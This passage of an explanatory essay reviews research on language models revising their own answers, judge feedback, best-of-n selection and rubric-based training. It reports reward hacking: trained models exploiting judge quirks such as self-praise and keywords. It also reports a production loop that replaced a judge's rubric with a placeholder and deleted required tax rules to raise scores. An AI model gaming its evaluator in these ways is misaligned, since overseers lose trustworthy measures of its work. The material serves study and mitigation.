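A fair test also has to account for computation, because a revision loop uses as much as generating several answers. When Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 debate maths problems, using nine responses per problem, accuracy was 83.0%. A majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

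### People and models revising the same answers

The models in those tests are long outdated. Tao and colleagues tested newer ones and compared them with 10 to 15 crowdworkers per task. The workers had the same instructions as the models and no outside help between the first answer and the revision. Most items had answers from four or five workers.

The first of three tasks was to read 908 film reviews and guess the rating from 1 to 10 that each reviewer had given. The second was to pick which of four explanations best accounted for the chosen answer to each of 709 maths questions, where the chosen answer could be wrong. The third was to answer 250 open-ended questions about the order and timing of events, and a language model graded the answers. The table gives results before and after revision. For film ratings, the error is the average squared difference from the true rating, so lower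 is better.

| Reviser | Film ratings, error | Maths, % right | Timing questions, % right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0 → 74.3 | 45.6 → 46.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6 → 77.5 | 49.2 → 48.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9 → 81.5 | 53.6 → 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1 → 78.7 | 52.8 → 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8 → 95.3 | 53.6 → 52.0 |
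| People, average | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 38.2 → 40.0 |

All five models got worse at film ratings, by 5.1% (Mistral Large) to 29.2% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), while people improved by 17.8% on average. In maths, the models barely changed and people gained five percentage points.

Even after revising, people's average error in rating films was higher than the first-pass error of four of the five models. People had more room to improve, but that can't fully explain their improvement, because the three best annotators started level with the best model, at an error of 1.60, and still reduced it to 1.21.

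Part of the models' decline came from the prompt. Tao and colleagues told the models that the earlier rating was another annotator's and asked whether they agreed, which may have encouraged changes. When the prompt told the models to revise only after identifying a specific error, they changed far fewer ratings, and the decline shrank but did not disappear.

Tao and colleagues also had each model answer again without seeing its first answer, to separate the effect of revising from that of trying again. They ran both versions ten times. In film ratings, every model did significantly worse when revising than when answering afresh. In maths, four models showed no significant difference, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did two points worse when revising. On the timing questions, Claude did about two points better when revising (54.8% against 53.0%). This gain is statistically significant, although Tao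 and colleagues write that they found none. They did not run this comparison for people, who may have improved partly through practice or because they caught careless slips on a second look.

In maths, the models could partly tell their wrong answers from their right ones, and changed the wrong ones 3 to 21 times as often. This doesn't help much if most answers are already right and most attempted corrections fail. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, then changes 2% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. It loses 16 right answers and changes 40 wrong ones. If a third of those 40 changes are correct, it gains about 13 right answers, for a net loss of about 3. In film ratings, the models could barely tell inaccurate ratings from accurate ones, and changed the inaccurate ones 0.9 to 1.6 times as often.

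Tao and colleagues then told the models whether each maths answer was right, without revealing the correct one. A model that ruled out its first answer and guessed among the other three would correct a third of its mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% and Claude 37%. GPT-4o did no better than guessing, and Llama and Mistral corrected only 17%. All five were still 1.1 to 7.4 points more accurate than when they revised unaided, partly because they kept at least 97% of their right answers. Reliable verdicts helped the weaker models mainly by keeping them from changing right answers.

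Extra passes did not help on the maths task. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 made up to five passes, either revising their own answers repeatedly, working from two of their own answers, or revising after seeing the other model's answer. Almost all the change came with the first revision. The only gain appeared when the weaker model saw the stronger one's answer, and it did not continue in later passes.

Two newer models did not improve either. GPT-5-mini's accuracy in maths fell from 96.8% to 96.4%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 84.2% to 83.1%. Tao and colleagues did not test either model on film ratings, where the older models had done worst.

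### Can revision add information?

Tao and colleagues explain these results with information theory. Let X be the question, Y the right answer and D the model's first answer. The model produces D from X and some random choices, so for anyone who already has X, D contains nothing further about Y:

H(Y | X, D) = H(Y | X)

H is entropy, which measures how uncertain Y remains given the variables after the bar. A model revising its answer has only X and D to work from. Tao and colleagues conclude that, without outside information, revision cannot reduce uncertainty about the answer.

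This argument works when the question doesn't give enough information to determine the answer. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) applies it to maths teaching. If a pupil's mistake fits two different misconceptions, a model can't identify the right one by reasoning for longer. It needs more evidence, such as the pupil's answer to another question. Film ratings are partly like this, because a lukewarm review might come with a 5 or a 6.

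This argument works much less well for maths. The question "What is 37 × 43?" fixes the answer at 1,591, so H(Y | X), the uncertainty about the answer given the question, is zero before any calculation. A model can still get it wrong and correct itself on a second attempt. The equation remains true, but it describes what an observer with unlimited computing power could infer without needing a second attempt.

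Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead define information relative to an observer with limited computing power, so computation can create usable information. Writing down 37 × 40 = 1,480 and 37 × 3 = 111 adds no information in the standard sense, but it makes 37 × 43 much easier to work out. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reconciles the two views. More computation can give a limited reasoner access to more of the information in its inputs, but never to more than they contain.

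Tao and colleagues' human results count against the stronger claim, because people also received no outside information between the two passes but still improved on all three tasks.

Tao and colleagues' measurements also don't test the equation directly. For maths, they calculate information gain as log₂(p₂ / p₁), where p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of runs that give the right answer before and after revision. If revision raises the proportion from 50% to 75%, the gain is 0.58 bits, whether or not the model received any outside information. They acknowledge that this is accuracy in another form. Their experiments are good evidence that these models gained little from revising under these prompts, but the theorem doesn't prove that no model could gain much.

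Other experiments have found gains without outside feedback. *From Stages to States* (2026) describes ReState, a method in which a model that handles text and images repeatedly re-evaluates its own reasoning. One round raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.6 points on one set of questions and by 1.1 to 2.7 on another, but by at most 0.5 on a third. Further rounds added a little more before the results levelled off. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers planted errors in several models' reasoning and let the models continue. Every model recovered from some of the errors within the same answer.

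A model may also be able to correct a mistake but fail to do so. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models overlooked errors in their own output but could correct the same errors when they came from an outside source. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" prompted some corrections. The researchers attribute the problem to training data with few examples of a writer noticing a mistake and fixing it.

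So a model revising the cover letter alone might notice a clumsy sentence it had missed. But if its instructions don't include the year of the workshops, it can't find the year by rereading the letter. It can't learn a particular recruiter's tastes that way either, and a judge's comments help with this only to the extent that the judge shares those tastes.

### When the feedback is exact

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues replaced the judge with a program that checks each draft against fixed rules and lists every remaining violation without error. The same rules determine success, so J equals Q in the earlier formula, with no quirk or random error, and any failure of revision comes from the reviser.

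They tested 19 models on three kinds of task, with 480 cases of each. Exact-length tasks required a text with a precise number of words, from 10 to 500, that kept certain words or phrases. Lexical tasks required particular words to appear, sometimes in set positions or at the ends of sentences. Compositional tasks combined a set number of sentences with forbidden words or limits on sentence length. The models could revise up to eight times and stopped as soon as a draft met every requirement.

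Average success across the three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% to 99.8%. The table gives the percentage of cases that six of the models solved in the first draft and after eight revisions.

| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Average after eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 → 99.6 | 71.9 → 99.8 | 96.5 → 100 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 → 99.0 | 52.9 → 98.8 | 98.5 → 99.2 | 99.0 |
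| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 → 96.2 | 51.3 → 82.3 | 96.9 → 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 → 79.4 | 33.3 → 50.8 | 71.3 → 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 → 30.0 | 24.6 → 40.2 | 75.0 → 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 → 1.5 | 22.7 → 24.2 | 26.0 → 26.5 | 17.4 |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never hit an exact length on its first draft, but with reliable feedback it had solved 32% of cases after one revision, 63% after two and 96% after four. The loop ended at the first success, so the share solved could not fall with further revisions, but the gains are still large.

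The gaps between models came from how well they revised as well as from their first drafts. When several models revised the same drafts by Llama 3.1 8B, Llama succeeded in 76% of cases, Gemma 2 9B in 34% and Qwen3 14B in 17%. Llama did even better with the other models' drafts.

To see where revision went wrong, Jiang and colleagues compared the change in word count that the feedback called for with the change the model made. If a letter has 320 words and needs 300, the correct change is −20. A model that cuts 30 words must then add 10, and if it adds only 5, the letter is still too short. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much and add too little. Another Qwen model typically left the word count unchanged when it needed to cut up to 10 words or add up to 20. Larger Qwen3 models were not consistently closer to the correct change.

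Failed runs often reproduced an earlier draft exactly. This happened in 85% of failures on exact-length tasks, 79% on lexical tasks and 90% on compositional tasks. About half of the failures on exact-length and lexical tasks, and 71% on compositional tasks, ended with three identical drafts in a row. These texts had reached fixed points, at least within the eight rounds, even though each came with an accurate list of what was still wrong.

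Runs that repeated drafts were also less likely to succeed later. Among exact-length runs still unsolved after four revisions, the odds of later success were about 5% as high for runs with only repeated drafts as for runs with no repeats, after adjusting for factors such as the remaining error. This is only an association, because a hard case could cause both the repetition and the failure.

Jiang and colleagues therefore tried deleting the earlier conversation when a model began to repeat itself, while keeping the current draft and feedback. On exact-length tasks, this raised the chance that the next draft was new by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B, but their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points, to 22% and 8%. With other models and tasks, deleting the history sometimes made repetition more common. Allowing more revisions also did little for most models.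 When they extended 144 failed runs to as many as 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded, 10 of them by Llama.

So a perfect judge doesn't guarantee that a loop converges on a correct text, though the strongest models in the study nearly always did converge on one. Their prose may still have been poor, because the program didn't check the quality of the writing. The same skill could also make a flawed judge more dangerous, because a model that can add exactly 20 words on request can presumably also add as much warmth or padding as the judge rewards.

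Running a program also gives accurate feedback, but that feedback is usually less complete, because an error message may not identify the cause. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, kept fixing more programs over several rounds of such feedback. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini, which don't, often stopped improving after one or two rounds.

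### Gains that come late

Most of the loops described so far made their largest gains early, but some improved slowly at first. In *GameAnything* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), coding agents added new content to existing computer games, based on material such as film clips, photographs or stories. A separate critic played each version and reported what was missing or broken. Qwen3.8-Flash's score for new content rose by only 0.8 points out of 100 after one round of revision, but by 14.8 after three. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 1.1 points after one round and 7.6 after three. Stopping after a disappointing first round would have missed most of these gains.

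However, the comparison between rounds isn't entirely fair. For 98 of the 125 tasks, the first revision lasted 40 minutes, while later ones lasted 60 and could draw on lessons from earlier tasks. The scores are also less certain than a check against a known answer, because they came from automatic checks, playtests and a model judge separate from the critic in the loop. On 40 submissions, the scores correlated with human ratings at 0.87.

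Using a stronger model sometimes produced a better score for less money than adding revision rounds. Qwen3.8-Flash scored 50.0 after three revisions, at a cost of $1.90 per task, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 51.4 on its first attempt, for $0.26.

### When one measure rises and another falls

In *GIER*, Dewri (2025) had models criticise and revise their answers using written descriptions of possible flaws. One task was to pick out the sentences in a privacy policy that answer a user's question. The models checked whether their answers left out relevant sentences or strayed from the topic.

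GPT-4.1's recall, the share of the relevant sentences it found, rose from 45% to 66%. Its precision, the share of its chosen sentences that were relevant, fell from 68% to 53%. It also tried to answer 33 of the 50 questions the policy did not answer, up from 21. Most measures settled by the third round.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the user. A lawyer checking for hidden clauses might accept extra sentences to avoid missing one, while someone who wants a quick answer might not. The usual way to give both measures equal weight is the F1 score:

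F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 scores calculated from the averages rose from about 0.54 to 0.59 for GPT-4.1 but fell slightly for the other three models, because they lost more precision than they gained in recall. With only 100 questions, these small differences are uncertain.

A judge that rewarded only recall would have scored all four models higher after revision. The instruction to look for missing sentences seems to have driven much of the change, because the models selected noticeably less when Dewri removed it. A rubric that penalises omissions more effectively than irrelevance could make a cover letter longer in the same way, even if the judge does not reward length itself.

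### The size of a revision

In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026) studied 15 people who used AI tools to solve 13 programming problems under contest conditions. The participants made 517 attempts, and the contest system ran hidden tests on each one to accept or reject it. Participants solved the problem on the first attempt in 60.3% of the 184 person-problem pairs, and within ten attempts in 83.7%.

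Bigger revisions were no more successful than smaller ones. The typical revision changed about half of the program, and the size of the change had essentially no correlation (0.0007) with improvement as rated by four model judges. Size also did not differ clearly between revisions that led to acceptance and those that did not. Changing one character can fix a program that a complete rewrite might leave broken by repeating the same wrong idea.

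This is another weakness of rules that stop a loop when the edits become small, because in these attempts a small edit could have been the one that solved the problem. The judges' ratings also could not replace the tests. On one of the hardest problems, the judges' combined ranking of a participant's program rose well into the upper part of the scale, but the contest system never accepted the program.

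## Stronger optimisation: many drafts, training and production loops

A loop of five rewrites gives the judge at most six drafts to choose from. Developers can search much harder by generating thousands of drafts and keeping the highest-scoring one, or by training a model on a judge's scores for hundreds of steps. A larger search is more likely to find the drafts that the judge overrates most.

### Choosing the best of many drafts

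In best-of-n, a model writes n drafts independently and the judge keeps the one it scores highest. Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far this moves the output from the original model. It compares how likely the selection procedure is to produce each text with how likely the model was to write it unaided, and it is zero when the two are the same. For best-of-n,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

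where log is the natural logarithm. To see where this comes from, rank all the drafts the model could write by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A draft at the very top is n times as likely to win as it was to appear in a single attempt, which gives log n. The winner usually falls somewhat short of the top, and averaging over where it lands subtracts (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives a divergence of 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.17 for n = 64, so sixteen times as many drafts produce only about five times the divergence. According to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), the formula gives an upper bound rather than an exact value. If a model writes the same cover letter every time, choosing among 64 copies changes nothing and the true divergence is zero.

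The formula doesn't apply to revision, because each rewrite starts from the last one instead of from scratch. Five rewrites can produce a letter that would almost never appear among six independent drafts.

### A large model in place of the truth

The standard reference on over-optimisation is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. They needed far more quality ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used most of the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to serve as imperfect judges.

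As the optimisation continued, the judge's score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in true score, R:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Reinforcement learning here means adjusting the model's weights to raise its scores. The constant α reflects the early benefit of following the judge, and β reflects how quickly the judge's mistakes reduce that benefit. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao, Schulman and Hilton found these formulas by trial and error. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

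The table shows what the best-of-n curve implies for invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Drafts (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, picking from 60,000 drafts is hardly better than picking from four.

Larger judges had a smaller β, so the true score peaked higher. More training data also helped, and judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The size of the model that wrote the answers mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter writer gained less from the same judge than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, since its answers were better to begin with, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence. This suggests that a better reviser doesn't over-optimise sooner, though the comparison covers only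 two sizes.

The main weakness is that the true score also comes from a model. If the large reward model favoured long answers and the judges learned to do the same, the experiment would count longer answers as better. The curves therefore show how far a small model's scores depart from a large one's, and the departure from human judgement could be greater.

### How much more data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons used to train the judge from 600 to 300,000 and chose among up to 8,192 answers. They also proved a limit on the true gain, for a simplified model in which quality follows a normal distribution:

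gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality among answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers relevant to a given request. The smaller term inside the brackets sets the limit. Once K exceeds the data term, searching harder cannot raise the limit, because the judge has too little data to choose well among the extra drafts.

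The data term grows very slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit it sets by only 37%. In the experiments, the peak true score closely followed the square root of log M (R² = 0.992 for the smallest judge). A curve based on log M fitted almost as well (0.990), so the exact shape is uncertain, but both curves show sharply diminishing returns. A developer can't expect to fix over-optimisation just by collecting a few times as many ratings.

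*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the same rise and fall in ordinary best-of-n and tests a remedy. The method lowers the scores of answers that differ from the reward model's training data, on the theory that the reward model makes its worst mistakes on such answers. With this penalty, performance kept improving as n grew. In the cover letter example, the penalty would lower the score of a 500-word letter if the judge had been trained on letters of 100 to 300 words.

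### Training a model on its own verdicts

Training on a judge's scores builds the judge's preferences into the model, whereas best-of-n leaves the model unchanged and starts the search afresh with each request. In an influential early example, *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write four answers to each of several thousand prompts and score them out of 5. They trained the model to make its highest-scoring answers more probable relative to its lowest-scoring ones, then repeated the process with the new model as both writer and judge.

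As judged by GPT-4, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval doubled, but its answers also became more than twice as long. The first iteration used only human-based training data, so the model's own verdicts affected training only from the second iteration.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reran the method on a newer model, Llama 3 8B, with a simple control on length. The shortest of the answers scoring close to the top became the preferred example, and the longest of those scoring close to the bottom became the rejected one. The table shows both results, with length in characters and length-controlled win rates for the rerun.

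| Iteration | Win rate, Yuan and colleagues | Length | Win rate, rerun | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 1,092 | 26.9% | 1,983 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 1,552 | 30.4% | 1,940 |
| 3 | 20.4% | 2,552 | 34.9% | 1,967 |
| 4 | – | – | 35.5% | 2,005 |

In the rerun, the win rate rose by almost nine points while answer length hardly changed, so the win rate could rise without longer answers. It had nearly stopped rising by the fourth iteration. Also training the model to judge better, by having it compare its own verdicts, raised the final win rate to 39.4%. The models and measures differ too much between the two runs to show how much of the original gain came from length.

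Other evidence on the original experiment is mixed. Yuan and colleagues compared answers to 50 instructions blind and, like GPT-4, found that the later models had a larger advantage over the baseline. The model's agreement with human rankings of answers also improved, from 78.7% to 81.7%. But on tests with known answers, accuracy fell between the first and third iterations, from 60.3% to 57.7% on school maths, from 57.5% to 53.1% on science questions and from 35.5% to 31.9% on factual ones. Scores on a broad test of general knowledge barely changed. The model seems to have learned to write answers that people and GPT-4 liked better, without becoming more accurate.

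These judges' weights changed with every iteration, so any preference for length could have grown stronger or weaker.

Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, provide small but more direct evidence on self-revision. They trained Llama 3 8B on its own answers, either unrevised or first revised with Self-Refine. Revision raised the ordinary win rate on AlpacaEval from 5.9% to 7.3%, but the length-controlled rate stayed at about 12%, and results on two other benchmarks fell slightly. The higher win rate was probably mostly due to longer answers.

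### Training against written rubrics

Since 2025, many developers have trained models on open-ended tasks by giving a judge a list of criteria for each question and rewarding the model for the share of criteria its answer meets. This resembles the cover letter loop, in which a judge applies the same rubric in every round, but with far more rounds.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 8B on medical questions for 600 steps with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade Qwen's answers to a separate set of questions. The score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%, while the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell to about 28%. On science questions, Claude's score fell much more steeply, from 67.5% to about 46%.

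Yang and colleagues argue that bias in the stronger judge could not explain the fall, since a fixed bias would shift its whole curve up or down without changing its shape. This is true only if the bias is the same for every answer. If Claude marked down long answers, for example, its scores would fall as the answers grew longer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and point out that the trained model's answers had also become more alike and template-like.

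Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used three strong models from different companies to check the judge. They measured the share of criteria the judge had newly marked as met since the last checkpoint that all three models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the majority of the three models on 83% of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%, a difference that gave little indication of how much the results would differ.

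The weaker judge made mundane mistakes, giving credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or merely mentioned the right topic. The pattern was the same with larger writers of 14 and 32 billion parameters, which agrees with the 2022 finding that the writer's size matters little.

Training with an accurate judge can still make a model's answers worse if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three checking models compare medical answers from the model trained with the stronger judge against those from the untrained model. The checking models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they weren't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

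The rubrics help explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts this kind of loss. These comparisons also rely on language models, and people might be more tolerant of long medical answers.

### Planting a known quirk

In all these experiments, the researchers had to infer the judge's quirks from the results. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added the quirks themselves in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They treated a judge's score as the sum of quality, bias and noise (J = Q + B + e), and created the bias by adding 0.5 to the score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature. They trained Qwen3 4B with four such quirks on two kinds of task. The table shows the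 training step at which the model began to exploit each quirk.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Following instructions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Never | 68 |
| Praise for the answer itself | 478 | 460 |
| A particular layout | 301 | Never |

This is the clearest evidence that a stable quirk can cause over-optimisation, which the essay experiment with GPT-3.5 could not show. It also shows that a quirk can remain in a judge for hundreds of steps without doing damage. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two unexploited features were too rare in the model's answers to be found during training. The model was quickest to exploit features that tended to appear in good answers early in training, and slowest to exploit self-praise, which appeared more often in bad ones. Their explanation is plausible, but six cases are too few to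 prove it.

The damage also varied with the quirk. Training without a planted quirk raised the model's score on a medical benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for particular words, the score still rose to 44.4, but with the bonus for self-praise, it fell to 36.1. So a quirk can cancel part of the gain from training or leave the model worse than it started, as expected from the worked example with letter length.

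A revision loop of five rounds is a much weaker search than these training runs, and it changes one text instead of a model. It may never find a rare feature that the judge likes. But a reviser that reads the judge's comments can be told directly which feature the judge favours, which these models could not. In the museum letter, one comment calling the opening flat was enough to produce "thrilled".

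### Production loops that rewrite instructions

Some companies run loops that fall between revision and training. One model rewrites another model's instructions, a judge scores the results, and the loop keeps changes that raise the score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, by the engineer Vansh Wahi, is a field report on several months of such loops in contract analysis, legal compliance and code review.

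The loop that raised a pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary the judge favoured came from this work. The judge was supposed to check whether the system's reasons for flagging a clause matched a human reviewer's. Nothing in the loop's history had pointed it towards particular keywords, but using them was easier than improving the system's reasoning.

The report also describes failures that didn't depend on the judge's preferences. In one case, a model replaced a judge's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, and the software silently recorded every score as 3 out of 5. Human scores clustered near 3, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop accepted the change. In another case, a software bug had labelled a contract as compliant when it lacked required tax clauses. The system correctly flagged the omission, but the judge marked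 this as a mistake, and the loop deleted the tax rules from the instructions.

Wahi also used a loop to tune a judge of code quality. The tuned judge gave exactly the same score as the reference on 80% of 15 cases, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, meaning that the judge's instructions had become too specific to those 15 cases. That is likely, but the drop could have other causes. With so few cases, 12 matches out of 15 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%. The labels differed too. Engineers had scored 15 of the 54 cases, and a model calibrated on their scores had labelled the other 39, so the larger test mostly measured agreement with another model.

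The report gives useful concrete cases, but it can't show how common such failures are. It has one author, every model came from one family, and the figures come from single runs on test suites of 9 to 100 cases, most with fewer than 20. Nobody outside the company can rerun the loops.

### Held-out cases and mechanical checks

The usual defence against overfitting is to keep some cases out of the loop and test on them separately. On Wahi's largest suite, one round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used in the loop and by 10.5 points on the 19 held out. Wahi considers this good evidence of real improvement, but the held-out gain is only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case.

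Held-out cases also can't reveal a quirk if the same judge scores them. The keyword-filled preamble would have raised the judge's scores just as much on new contracts. Someone has to score the held-out cases another way, such as by human review.

Mechanical checks catch some of what a judge misses. In Wahi's later design, simple rules limit the size of each change and check that the instructions still produce readable output. A model then reviews the change, but it can't approve anything the rules reject. The system reverses a change if the pass rate then falls. Over about 50 rounds, these safeguards blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six had passed both the rules and the model's review before lowering the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from measuring results rather than from the rules.

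For the cover letter, a developer could set a limit of 300 words and require every date to match the CV. In the worked example, the limit alone would stop the letter at its best length, however much the judge rewarded extra words. But the developer would need to know the right limit, and rules like these can't detect a dull opening.

### Reasons, quotations and changing criteria

Having a judge give its reasons before its score seems to help a little. Wahi rewrote the code judge's rubric over four rounds, and agreement with the reference scores fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Requiring reasons first, with the same rubric, then raised agreement to 51.9%. The gain over the original judge was only three cases out of 54, smaller than the gain over the worst round. But the result fits Soumik's finding that reasoning first weakened judges' preference for Markdown.

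Requiring evidence is a stricter version of the same idea. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a judge gave high scores to answers that merely claimed to be correct. When the judge had to quote supporting text for each content criterion, the average score fell from 0.83. This reduces the reward for empty claims, but it would not stop a reviser from adding real but unnecessary material.

Yang and colleagues tried to make the rubric harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the same trick would not work every time. With half the criteria removed, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from the stronger judge late in training was 57.4% instead of 50.4% on science questions, and 30.1% instead of 28.2% on medical ones. Scores still declined, but by less. In a revision loop, the equivalent would be to have the judge comment on a different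 part of the rubric each round, which none of these studies tried.

*RubricArmor* (2026) argues for repairing flawed criteria before training begins, and Mahmoud and colleagues' results support this.

### Several judges, or a better one

Using several different judges helps only to a degree. Aouad and colleagues cite a study by Jacob Eisenstein and others, which found that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes the success of such methods as varied. Mahmoud and colleagues used three models from different companies, but all three tended to prefer the worse answers when given the same incomplete rubric. Giving each judge different information about the task may help more, for example by showing the rubric to one judge but not another.

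A better judge had a clearer effect. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B cut the loss of overall quality, as rated without a rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science questions.

Developers can also retrain the judge on fresh human ratings as the writer changes, so that it learns about the new kinds of answer. Under some simplifying assumptions, the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning implies that dividing the same optimisation among k successive judges adds βd log k to the true score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not test this prediction. Retraining also requires the human effort that the loop was meant to save.

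### Stopping early

If quality rises and then falls, stopping at the peak avoids the loss and can help more than the other remedies. On science questions, Yang and colleagues' model peaked at 67.5% with the rubric unchanged, higher than the 57.4% it averaged late in training with half the criteria removed.

The peak is hard to find. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the training judge's score was highest at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so it gave no reason to stop. Rules based on the size of the edits don't help either. A common safeguard in training is a penalty on KL divergence, which discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping early, so the developer still had to decide how far to let the model move.

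Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric's requirements. Within each run, its movement closely tracked the three checking models' scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the scores' peak. Because the signal depends on changes in the model's weights, it can't be used to decide when to stop revising a single letter. The most direct way to decide that is to have a few recruiters compare drafts from different rounds blind, then revise later letters for as many rounds as the preferred draft had.

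## Delphi experiments in which revision improved accuracy

A Delphi panel uses the median of its own estimates in place of a judge. In experiments on questions with known answers, the median moved towards the truth more often than away from it.

### Almanac questions

Dalkey ran a large series of these experiments at RAND in 1968. The panellists were paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, in groups of 11 to 30. They estimated numbers they wouldn't know, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965 or of suicides in the US in 1967. After answering 20 questions, the students typically saw the median and quartiles (the limits of the middle half) of the group's answers, then answered again. In most of the experiments, they received no other information.

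The first answers to a question often differed by a factor of 10,000. The second answers were much closer together, and the group's median was more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51 and unchanged on 80. When the median changed, it improved 64% of the time. If improvement and decline were equally likely, a result this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. Declines did not outnumber improvements in any of the 11 groups.

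The improvements were small, though. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, measured a group's error as

error = |ln(median / true value)|

so that half the true value counts as just as wrong as twice the true value. In the control groups of four series of experiments, a round of feedback cut the average error by only 4 to 5%. An error of 1.00, which means being off by a factor of about 2.7, would typically fall to 0.96, or a factor of 2.6.

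Individual students improved more than the group medians did, but Dalkey attributed much of this to people with extreme answers moving towards the middle. The median is the stricter test because greater agreement alone doesn't improve it. If everyone adopted the first median, the new median would be just as wrong.

### Those who held and those who moved

To find out why the median usually improved, Dalkey divided the students on each question into "holdouts", who repeated their first answer, and "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts tended to start nearer the median. They also tended to start nearer the truth than either the swingers or the group as a whole.

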